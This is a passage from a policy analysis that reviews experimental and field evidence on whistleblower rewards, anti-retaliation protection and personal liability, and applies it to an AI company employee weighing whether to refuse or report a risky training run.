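That advantage would probably shrink outside the laboratory, because the experimenters always knew who had stayed silent and a regulator usually does not. If a regulator caught one silent employee in twenty, a 50-point fine would cost each silent employee an average of 2.5 points, less than the 6 points it costs to report. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think rewards are often the better choice when the authorities lack information. The duty to report is also attractive, because it raised reporting by 22 percentage points and cost almost nothing.

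None of these incentives clearly reduced the wrongdoing itself. One of 17 potential wrongdoers took the extra points when there was no incentive to report, compared with 6 of 18 with the high reward for reporting.

### When money backfires

Money can reduce reporting if it weakens the moral reasons for it, an effect psychologists call motivational crowding out. Suppose an employee deciding whether to report values a clear conscience at $200,000. If a $50,000 reward makes the report feel mercenary and halves that value, her reasons to report are worth $150,000 in total instead of $200,000. A $150,000 reward would more than make up for the loss, so small rewards are the most likely to reduce reporting.

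Most experiments have found that offering money makes people more willing to report wrongdoing, but Feldman and Lobel found some cases in which it made them less willing. Minimum thresholds for rewards may cause a similar problem. The US tax authority's reward program, for example, applies only when at least $2 million is in dispute. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg tested such thresholds on 166 graduate accounting students and found that a reward program could make people less willing to report a fraud too small to qualify, according to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing* (2018). A program that pays only for violations might likewise discourage reports of lawful dangers like Lena's run.

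Payment can also reduce reporting in a real workplace. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on colleagues' absences. Among employees told that their reports could lead to penalties for colleagues, 15% reported an absence without payment and 10% did so for payment. Among those promised that nobody would pass their reports to the government, payment raised reporting from 6% to 12%. The employees seem to have objected to taking money for getting a colleague punished. An AI researcher might feel less guilty about reporting a senior manager's decision to start a dangerous run than about reporting a teammate's mistake.

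Outsiders' opinions of a whistleblower can also matter. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of California, Santa Barbara, that divided 471 students into small firms and a six-person "public". Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did team exercises meant to build loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's shared earnings by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public $1. An employee could pay $2.50 to report the manager, who would then lose $7.

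Some employees could earn a $5 reward for reporting. Some also knew that the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The researchers varied whether the public knew that the manager's crime was costing it money.

When the public did not know about the harm, the reward raised the share of employees willing to report from 19% to 59%. When the public could also send employees faces showing approval or disapproval, the shares were lower, at 9% without the reward and 40% with it. These employees may have expected people who saw no harm to regard them as snitches.

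When the public knew about its losses and could respond by sending faces, the reward raised reporting from 18% to 57%. When the public knew but could not respond, reporting stayed at just over 20% with or without the reward. Butler and colleagues suggest that the visible harm gave employees a stronger moral motive, which the money weakened. They had not designed the experiment to test this explanation, and each group had only 20 to 35 employees.

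Coxon's resignation post reached millions, but few could see a specific harm his employer had caused. The experiment suggests that public attention may discourage employees from speaking out when the danger is hard for outsiders to see, a problem that a confidential report avoids.

Rewards might also tempt employees to bypass their company, and Iwasaki's model predicts this when the reward is very large. But in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki argues that critics overstate the risk, because people who care about others have reason to report both inside and outside the company.

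### Protection and false reports

Shipman (2015) describes research from North Carolina State University and Bucknell University which found that strong anti-retaliation policies encouraged employees to report internally, but money did not necessarily do so.

Whether extra reports reduce wrongdoing is a harder question. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this on 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, an employer could make money by harming a third person. An employee could report the employer, even if the employer had done nothing wrong. A prosecutor then decided whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. The employer could also dismiss the employee.

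Some employees were more productive than the outsider who would replace them, and others were less productive. Without whistleblower protection, employers dismissed the more productive employees 30% of the time when they reported and 1% of the time when they stayed silent. Employers lost money by dismissing these employees, so they apparently cared about punishing them.

In other sessions, employers could not dismiss any employee who reported. This imitates a law that protects employees who reasonably believe their reports are true, assuming every report looks plausible when the employee makes it.

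| | No protection | Protection for any report |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees: reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| More productive employees: reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees: reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees: reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Prosecutors investigated a report | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that escaped detection | 29% | 38% |

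With whistleblower protection, employees reported more real misconduct, but prosecutors detected less of it because they ignored about a third of the reports. Misconduct did not fall. Employers with less productive staff misbehaved in 38% of rounds without protection and 39% with it. Among employers with more productive staff, the rate rose from 42% to 56%, although that difference was not statistically significant.

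Prosecutors seem to have been more suspicious of protected employees than the evidence justified. To test whether false reports explained the distrust, Mechtenberg and colleagues ran sessions in which the employee got protection only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Less productive employees then reported innocent employers in just 19% of cases, and more productive employees in 5%. About 76% of reports were true, compared with 71% in the sessions without protection, but prosecutors investigated only 79% of reports, down from 93%.

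Mechtenberg and colleagues do not recommend requiring proof as policy, even though employees in the experiment still reported over 80% of real misconduct under that rule. This is partly because an investigation in the laboratory settled the facts immediately, while real whistleblowers can wait years for a court to confirm what they said.

False reports may be rarer in AI companies as well. Students protected for any report risked nothing by accusing an innocent employer, but a researcher who does so could damage her reputation in a small field even if the law protects her job.

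The less productive employees in these sessions were also easy to replace with somebody better, so the experimenters repeated the experiment with weaker replacements. This is closer to the position of AI researchers, who are scarce. In this version, protection raised the reporting of real misconduct from about 50% to over 90%, and misconduct among employers with less productive staff fell from 50% to 32%. Prosecutors again investigated only 65% of reports.

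These results suggest that the office receiving reports about AI needs enough staff and technical skill to check them. Otherwise, a stronger law could bring in more reports while officials act on a smaller share of them.

### Reporting to someone who benefits

Lena's first option is to report inside the company, to people who may profit from the run. Schmolke and Utikal studied this in a second experiment with 364 people, in which the authority might gain from the wrongdoing, lose from it or be unaffected.

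Authorities who had gained from the wrongdoing took an average of 8 points from the wrongdoer, compared with 62 for unaffected authorities and 73 for those who had lost. Potential whistleblowers expected the authorities who had gained to take about 45 points. An employee may likewise overestimate how strongly executives who want a project to go ahead will respond to a report about it.

Among victims of the wrongdoing, 76% were willing to report it when the authority had also lost, but only 41% were when the authority had gained.

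An internal reporting channel may be worse than none if the punishment for misconduct is weak. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory study in which punishment was mild and hesitantly applied. Almost nobody used the reporting system, and misconduct was more common with it than without it. The internal channel that SB 53 requires could have a similar weakness, because the act does not oblige a company to stop a run that an employee reports.

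### From students to AI researchers

The largest fine in the German experiment was €2.50, whereas refusing the run would cost Lena an expected $540,000 in the earlier example. People who give up €0.30 for their principles may not give up their savings. But the harm in the experiment was also tiny, and Lena might accept a much larger loss to prevent deaths. These experiments cannot show whether the desire to avoid a personal loss or the desire to prevent harm grows faster as the stakes rise.

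The students in the experiments on rewards and protection also knew whether someone had broken the rules, whereas Lena has to judge a 1% risk that her manager considers acceptable. This uncertainty gives an employee who would profit from the run an easy reason to stay silent, so reporting could be even rarer than the 12% in the German experiment. The uncertainty also makes an honest mistake more likely.

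A more basic gap is that the experiments on fines, rewards and protection did not test refusal. They measured reporting, and the employees in them could not decline to take part in the wrongdoing. Other research combines the two acts. Wellman, Mayer and colleagues (2016), for example, define "moral objection" to include both speaking up and refusing to participate. Results for the combined category cannot show whether a law would lead Lena to refuse the run or to report it and then start it.

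In a more direct test, researchers would pay working engineers to complete a project and then ask them to run a system with a known safety flaw. The engineers could comply, refuse, report the flaw, or both refuse and report it. Some would have a written guarantee of full pay if they refused, and others would face a personal penalty if the system failed. If 14% refused without either rule, as in the Amsterdam experiment, the researchers would need about 130 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a rule doubled the refusal rate.

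## What records from other industries show about protection and rewards

Records from hospitals, factories and listed companies cover employees who risked their jobs, while people in laboratory experiments risk a few euros. But the records are harder to interpret because nobody assigned whistleblower laws at random. If reports of fraud rise after a state passes a whistleblower law, the law may have encouraged them, or a scandal may have produced both the law and the reports.

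A natural experiment reduces this problem by using a change that affects some people but not others, for reasons unrelated to their behavior. Suppose complaints rise from 100 to 130 a year in states that adopt a law, and from 100 to 120 in similar states that do not. The general trend accounts for 20 of the extra complaints, so the law's effect is about 10. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It works only if both groups of states would have followed the same trend without the law.

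### When losing a job hurts less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are fired but don't change whistleblower law. After these increases, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so many of the extra complaints were probably justified. The effects were concentrated in firms with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely.

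An abstract for a seminar on the same research, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. This is an extrapolation, because unemployment benefits replace only part of a worker's pay. If it is right, about 100 of every 137 complaints made under such a law would have been made anyway, and many employees would still stay silent for reasons other than fear of dismissal.

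### When states let dismissed workers sue

*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) studied the public-policy claim that Lena might bring in California. One state recognized such claims in 1970, 15 did by 1980, and 42 did by 1990, so the researchers could compare injury rates in states that had adopted the rule with rates in states that had not.

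Adopting the rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%, starting the following year. Fatal injury rates in the United States fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, and the spread of the rule explains about 14% of that decline. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. The likely reason is that workers who could sue over a dismissal were more willing to report hazards or claim compensation for injuries, which made unsafe workplaces more expensive for employers.

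Anti-retaliation statutes had weaker effects than public-policy claims. Statutes protecting workers who claimed compensation made no measurable difference on average, and the results for whistleblower statutes varied with the method of analysis. Statutes reduced injuries more in states where employers faced larger penalties, and public-policy claims may have worked better because they can bring punitive damages. This is a reason to doubt that California's $10,000 Labor Code penalty alone would do much to restrain a large AI company.

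The public-policy rule also had a much larger effect at unionized employers. Unions can tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, whereas an AI researcher without a union may have to find a lawyer herself.

The rule also covers some refusals, but Johnson and colleagues measured only injuries, so the improvement may have come entirely from reports and compensation claims. Most of these workers were protecting themselves or their coworkers, while Lena is worried about strangers.

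### Paying for information

In a 2010 study of 216 US corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed more cases than any other group, but only 17% of the total. The media and regulators outside the financial markets each exposed 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021). In a sample of 17 employee whistleblowers, 82% were dismissed, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

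Dyck and his coauthors also found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may explain the difference. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep 15–30% of the money recovered, and many healthcare frauds involve government money. But healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of rewards.

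Dey and colleagues ran a better test, using 5,138 whistleblower lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. Federal appeals courts made rulings in 1994, 2002 and 2007 that increased the likely payout in some parts of the country. One ruling allowed whistleblowers to recover more than they had alleged in their first complaint. The researchers compared courts bound by these rulings with other courts.

The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case there, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted baseless claims, the department would probably have dropped more cases quickly.

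Iwasaki's model predicts that very large rewards will lead employees to bypass their employers. Dey and colleagues found no sign of this. They estimated that when rewards increased, the share of cases in which the employee had first complained internally changed by between -1.5 and +3.3 percentage points. But they could study only disputes that became lawsuits, not problems that companies fixed after an internal complaint. They also tested increases in an existing reward, which may affect employees differently from a new one.

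Employees who complained internally before suing said their employers had ignored 60% of the allegations and investigated 6%. In 37% of cases, the employee said the company fired her, and about 20% reported no retaliation. These figures come from the employees' own lawsuits and probably exaggerate how badly companies usually respond, since someone whose employer took her seriously had less reason to sue.

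Whistleblowers' losses look smaller over the longer term. Dey and colleagues compared whistleblowers with coworkers of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the lawsuit, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3–8.6% lower, or $5,500–$6,500 a year. But the researchers estimated income from the median income of each person's neighborhood, so they would have missed any pay cut that did not make someone move. Among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average gap between jobs was 1.1 years, and 52% found a next job at least as good as their old one.

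The researchers estimated the expected reward at about $140,000 by multiplying an 18.5% chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of 20%. Most whistleblowers therefore received nothing, while those who succeeded got an average of $760,000, typically four years after filing.

For an employee who earns $50,000, an expected reward of $140,000 is almost three years' pay. For the median Anthropic engineer, who earns about $557,000, it is about three months' pay. For that engineer's expected reward to equal three years' pay at the same odds, the average settlement would have to be about $45 million. A share of a $1 million SB 53 fine would fall far short of three years' pay.

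### How companies respond to reports

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, found that companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively after a whistleblower allegation than comparable companies did. The improvement lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. Wilde identified 317 public companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*.

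Wilde's explanation, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, is that a complaint warns managers that regulators may look at them more closely. This is plausible, but employees may have complained when misreporting was unusually bad and likely to fall anyway. Using comparison companies only partly solves this problem.

Investors may also punish a company. *Whistle Blowing* reports that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over the five days around a public allegation of financial misconduct, and by 7.3% when the allegation was that the company had manipulated its earnings. A 2.8% fall would take $22.4 billion off the value of an $800 billion AI company, far more than an SB 53 fine. But investors might care less about a safety warning than about false accounts, and a private company has no public share price.

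Whistleblowing can also deter people at other organizations. According to *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (2017), depositors suddenly moved money out of tax havens when an insider leak first exposed a tax-haven bank's customers. Banks known to help with tax evasion lost market value, with the largest losses at those most involved and none at banks with no known ties to evasion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes research suggesting that the SEC's reward program had a deterrent effect on public companies.

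Whistleblowers may help regulators punish misconduct too. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases with a whistleblower had higher fines, longer prison sentences for executives and faster enforcement. This may be partly because employees are more likely to report the worst frauds.

### How often complainants win

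The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and about two dozen other federal laws. It would probably handle complaints under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act too, unless the department moves such cases to another office, as it has proposed.

In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Moberly examined every Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower decision from the law's first three years. OSHA resolved 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative law judges, who hear appeals within the Labor Department, found for employees in 6 of 93 cases.

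Most of these employees lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected two-thirds of the complaints because they did not meet the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and judges rejected 95% of the cases they heard on such grounds. Some complaints failed because the employees worked for private subsidiaries or contractors, and others because the employees had reported fraud in general instead of securities fraud. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day filing deadline. Congress later extended the deadline to 180 days, but the federal AI bill appears to use 90 days.

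Even when employees met the legal requirements, OSHA found retaliation in only 10.7% of cases, while the judges found it in 55.6%. Moberly concluded that OSHA tended to misapply the contributing-factor test, partly because it lacked resources. A later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80% of whistleblower investigations missed at least one essential step, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

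The win rate did not improve as the law became familiar. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that OSHA had upheld 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211 by May 2011. The table combines OSHA's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest year on OSHA's statistics page as of May 2026. It includes the aviation law because the AI bill uses the same procedure.

| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley (803 outcomes) | Aviation law (484) | All laws (19,003) |
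|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Settled | 19% | 17% | 24% |
| Dismissed | 58% | 68% | 57% |
| Employee took the case to court | 11% | 0% | 2% |
| Withdrawn | 10% | 12% | 16% |

Counting settlements raises the success rate considerably, to about one Sarbanes-Oxley complainant in five, which is close to the 25% chance of winning in Lena's original example. At 20%, with the other numbers unchanged, refusing the run would cost her $552,000 instead of $540,000. These rates exclude later victories in court, but a settlement may pay much less than the employee lost. The "strong protection" in the example assumed a 90% chance of recovering everything, which is far above any rate in OSHA's record.

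Some complaints are weak, so a low success rate does not prove that the agency rejects good claims. The rate also does not measure how many employers the law deterred from retaliating. But an employee who looks up these odds before reporting would have good reason to worry.

She would also have to wait. In fiscal year 2025, the average unfinished OSHA investigation was 151 days old, down from 187 the year before, according to OSHA's budget request. Even 151 days is more than twice the 60 days an H-1B worker usually has to find a new sponsor. The whistleblower staff shrank from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. For fiscal year 2027, the Labor Department proposed moving 38 of those positions to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would also take over enforcement of every whistleblower law except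 the main workplace-safety act. The change might speed up Sarbanes-Oxley cases by giving them their own staff, or delay them further while the new office learns the work.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, by Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker, examines what would persuade employees to contact a government office for AI whistleblowers. Beri and Baker randomly chose 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers used interviews, news reports and academic articles to record 58 facts about each case, and gave a range where information was missing.

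At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also held a grudge. Money was a motive in 27% of cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Half first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83% eventually went outside it.

Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unfairly, so the 30% chance of dismissal in Lena's example is more realistic than it seemed from the overall retaliation rate of 57–67%. Whistleblowing damaged 43–57% of careers and helped 17–30%. Four people received death threats.

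Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker do not conclude from this that anonymity is unimportant, because lists of famous whistleblowers naturally contain few anonymous ones, and people under severe stress may not think to protect themselves.

Their ten recommendations can be grouped by purpose:

- **Money:** Pay whistleblowers a share of the penalty, perhaps more than the SEC's 10–30%, and make penalties large enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law.
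- **Safety:** Ban retaliation, protect people who face threats of violence, accept anonymous tips, and secure the office's computers against hackers.
- **Capacity:** Hire enough staff to examine the tips.
- **Trust and advice:** Publicize the office, get officials and industry leaders to endorse it, and help employees judge whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The advice service could be especially useful to Lena, who does not know whether a 1% risk counts as a substantial danger. Publicity also matters. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out that employees are often unaware of such programs or doubt that regulators will act. Staffing may be the hardest recommendation to meet. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 employees is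 far too small.

The 30 cases cannot show which of these measures would persuade a silent employee to speak. Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing, and 870 of them find it morally troubling. If 26 of those 870 report it, along with 4 of the other 130, then 87% of the whistleblowers have a moral motive. But about 3% of each group reported, so moral concern made no difference to whether they spoke up. To learn whether moral concern affects reporting, researchers need to know how many troubled employees said nothing.

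The findings on fear have the same problem. At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, but all of them reported anyway. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent and used what they found when judging motives, but it was too sparse to publish. Their sample also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing, so it cannot show what makes a report succeed.

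### Fraud and disputed danger

Most of the evidence from other industries concerns fraud. A false invoice leaves a document, a payment and a victim with a measurable loss. An investigator can check these years later, and a court can award the whistleblower part of the money recovered. Even so, fewer than 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits ended in a settlement.

Lena has a forecast. If she reports a 1% risk and the run goes well, nobody can tell whether she was wrong or the company was lucky. There is no money to recover and share with her. She also has much less time, because the run starts on Monday. Among Beri and Baker's ongoing cases with a known end date, the wrongdoing lasted a median of about three years, and the average Justice Department investigation in the False Claims Act study took 409 days.

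Workplace-safety complaints are a closer comparison for AI research because they concern harm that may not have happened yet. But a workplace inspector can often see a missing guardrail and compare it with a written rule. Few written rules exist for isolating an AI agent, and an inspector might need weeks to understand the system.

Some reports by AI company employees would more closely resemble reports of fraud. A company might invent test results, hide an incident that SB 53 requires it to report, or skip a safeguard promised in its published framework. Each leaves records that an official could check, so evidence from fraud cases is a better guide here to how employees would respond to protection and rewards.

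None of these studies shows how protection or rewards affect refusals. OSHA's published outcomes do not separate employees who refused work from those who reported it. Moberly urged Congress to overturn early decisions that denied Sarbanes-Oxley protection to employees who had refused to break the law. Refusals are also harder to count than reports, because a report of fraud may lead to a lawsuit and a settlement, while an employee who prevents a fraud by refusing to help may leave no public record.

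## What happened in other fields when individuals were held liable

Personal liability puts employees at legal risk if they go along with risky research, while whistleblower laws protect those who refuse or report it. Doctors and bank managers have worked under personal liability for years, and a few engineers and scientists have faced prison.

### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The best measurement of liability's effects comes from US military hospitals. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, service members generally cannot sue the government over malpractice by military doctors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine* (2023). Service members' spouses and children can, and any of these patients can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

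In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit changes care. Suppose a civilian hospital spends $150 more than a military one on the average service member, but only $100 more on the average family member. The $100 reflects differences between the hospitals, and the remaining $50 reflects the service member's inability to sue at the military hospital. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many service members to civilian care, where they could sue.

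Both methods gave similar results. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) reports that immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, and that patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients' health. Liability seems to have made doctors more cautious without improving their decisions, though the researchers call their evidence "suggestive". The results may not apply outside the military, because military doctors are more likely to be salaried than other doctors and service members are healthier than most patients.

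The military doctors did not have to pay damages themselves. Under a bill that President Ford signed, the only remedy for malpractice by military medical staff was a claim against the government (Cannon, 1976, White House memo, *Defense Medical Personnel Malpractice Liability Protection Act*). But after a payout, a committee reviews each doctor involved. If it finds negligence, the doctor's name goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, which can affect their credentials, according to ACEP Now. The study therefore suggests that liability can change professionals' behavior even when their employer pays all the damages. AI researchers have no license or comparable record to protect, so indemnification would probably remove more of the deterrent for them.

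Liability might affect testing differently at an AI company than in medicine. A scan that finds nothing wrong helps a doctor in court, but the tests Lena wants could produce evidence that she knew about a danger. They may also be more useful than a doctor's extra scan, because the isolation setup has already failed once.

### Bank managers who answer for a named area

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to show which executives were responsible for their banks' failures. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, in force for banks since 2016, requires each bank to record which senior manager is responsible for each major area. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes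 this as a shift from collective responsibility toward individual accountability.

One case from banking resembles a risky launch at an AI company. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA targeted Abarca rather than the engineers who carried out the move, and found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the new system's supplier properly.

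Regulators have also used the regime to protect a whistleblower. In 2018, they fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 over his attempt to identify the author of an anonymous letter.

Most of the evidence on whether managers behave differently comes from the managers and firms themselves. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that the PRA's own evaluation found the regime had led senior people to take more responsibility for their actions. About 95% of the 120 firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behavior. But Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that those firms were less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 covered, and a firm has an obvious reason to give its regulator a favorable answer.

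UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. It reported that banks had become more cautious about risk, but found less evidence of change among more junior staff, according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Australia has a similar regime. *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* draws on a survey and 41 interviews at 15 organizations there, and reports that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. Neither study measures whether these regimes reduced failures at banks.

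The Senior Managers and Certification Regime offers some evidence on whether personal liability drives good people away. In interviews described by Oxford Law Blogs (2024), people in the industry saw little effect on recruitment or retention and did not support reports that candidates were demanding "danger money". Slow official approval of new managers caused more trouble, particularly for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) set out to reduce such burdens on firms, and the PRA published the first phase of its own changes in April 2026. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2026), the Bank of England still credits the regime with making the financial system safer.

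Such a regime for AI would name an executive responsible for keeping AI agents isolated. That executive would have a personal reason to give Lena her month of tests, so she might not need to refuse.

Britain also made it a crime for a senior manager to make a decision that causes a bank to fail. The manager must have known of the risk, and their conduct must have fallen far below what was reasonable. The maximum sentence is seven years, but prosecutors appear never to have used the offense. It applies only after the bank has failed, so it would be a poor model for preventing an AI catastrophe.

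### Certainty and severity

In the model of Lena's choice, the chance of a penalty and its size matter equally. A 5% chance of losing $10 million after an accident and a 50% chance of losing $1 million both cost her $500,000 on average. Research on crime suggests that real people respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size.

Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime better than the severity of the punishment. In one randomized study he reviews, an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay, worked well at getting people to pay overdue court fines. Longer sentences did much less to deter crime. Extra prison time for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and a careful study in Florida found almost no drop in offending at 18, when young people start to face adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law threatened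 people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third, and was associated with about 20% fewer arrests in that group. The cost of the added imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

Being caught can harm people even if they aren't convicted, because friends, family and employers may turn away from them. This might strongly affect AI researchers, whose careers depend on reputation in a small field.

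Most of Nagin's evidence concerns street crime, and evidence on companies is weaker. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) found 265 eligible studies of legal measures against corporate crime. Punishments tended to reduce offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant. The only consistent effect came from regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, and only in studies of individuals. Less rigorous studies were more likely to find that the measures worked. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later analysis of 58 studies, found that regulatory policy was the only strategy that significantly deterred companies on its own, and its results varied between types of study.

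Criminal cases against employees of large companies often end without a prison sentence. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Buell, 2024) examined 60 criminal cases over mortgage-backed securities and the rigging of interest rates and currency markets. These cases led to only 13 prison sentences, although federal prosecutors normally win almost every case. Buell did not try to measure deterrence, but an employee who knew this record would have less reason to fear prison.

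This research suggests that inspections and reliable records of who approved each run would serve an AI regulator better than a longer maximum sentence. Lena's manager could respond more to a possible inspection on Monday than to a ten-year sentence that nobody expects a court to impose.

### Volkswagen's engineers

Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. James Liang, an engineer who had worked there for 35 years, helped develop the software. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2016 and cooperated with investigators. Oliver Schmidt, who ran Volkswagen's environmental and engineering office in the US, helped mislead regulators and pleaded guilty in 2017.

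Prosecutors asked for a sentence of up to three years and a $20,000 fine for Liang, according to DW. The judge gave him 40 months and a $200,000 fine after taking his cooperation into account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Schmidt received 84 months, according to the department's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*.

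Their superiors have fared better so far. US prosecutors charged the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in 2024 and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. In May 2025, a German court convicted four other former managers and engineers. It sentenced two to prison but gave the most senior, a former head of development, a suspended sentence.

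When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the US, it admitted that some of its engineers had objected in 2006. A manager decided to continue anyway and told them, in effect, not to get caught. The engineers already risked prosecution, but punishment must have seemed remote, since no court sentenced anyone for another 11 years.

The judge hoped that Liang's sentence would deter other engineers. There is no good evidence on whether it did, and it would be hard to separate its effect from that of the billions of dollars Volkswagen paid in penalties.

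### A death in a UCLA laboratory

In December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing up a chemical that ignites in air when her syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat, and her clothes caught fire. She died of her burns 18 days later. Two months before the fire, UCLA safety inspectors had reported that people in the laboratory were working without lab coats.

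Three years after the fire, prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemist who ran the laboratory, with willfully breaking state safety rules. The charges concerned a lack of training, unsuitable clothing and a failure to correct unsafe conditions. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. The prosecutors dropped the case against the board in 2012 after the university agreed to adopt safety measures across its campuses and establish a $500,000 scholarship in Sangji's name.

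Harran reached a deal in 2014 without pleading guilty. He agreed to do 800 hours of community service, teach science to students from poor neighborhoods and pay $10,000 to a burn center. A judge later dismissed the charges. Sangji's family thought the deal far too lenient.

The prosecution led to requirements that UCLA improve its training, written procedures and protective equipment. Its effect on other laboratories is less clear, because the death itself frightened many chemists. UCLA had also tightened its rules before prosecutors charged anyone.

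Harran was in a position more like Lena's manager's than Lena's, because he was responsible for his staff's working conditions. The earlier inspection made it hard for him to say that nobody had noticed the problem. A written warning from Lena could make it hard for her manager to say the same.

### Edited embryos in China

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences, one of them suspended. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and none faced charges.

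China had official guidelines against starting pregnancies with edited embryos, but no law specifically made it a crime, so the court convicted the three men of practicing medicine without a license. It also found that they had forged ethics documents.

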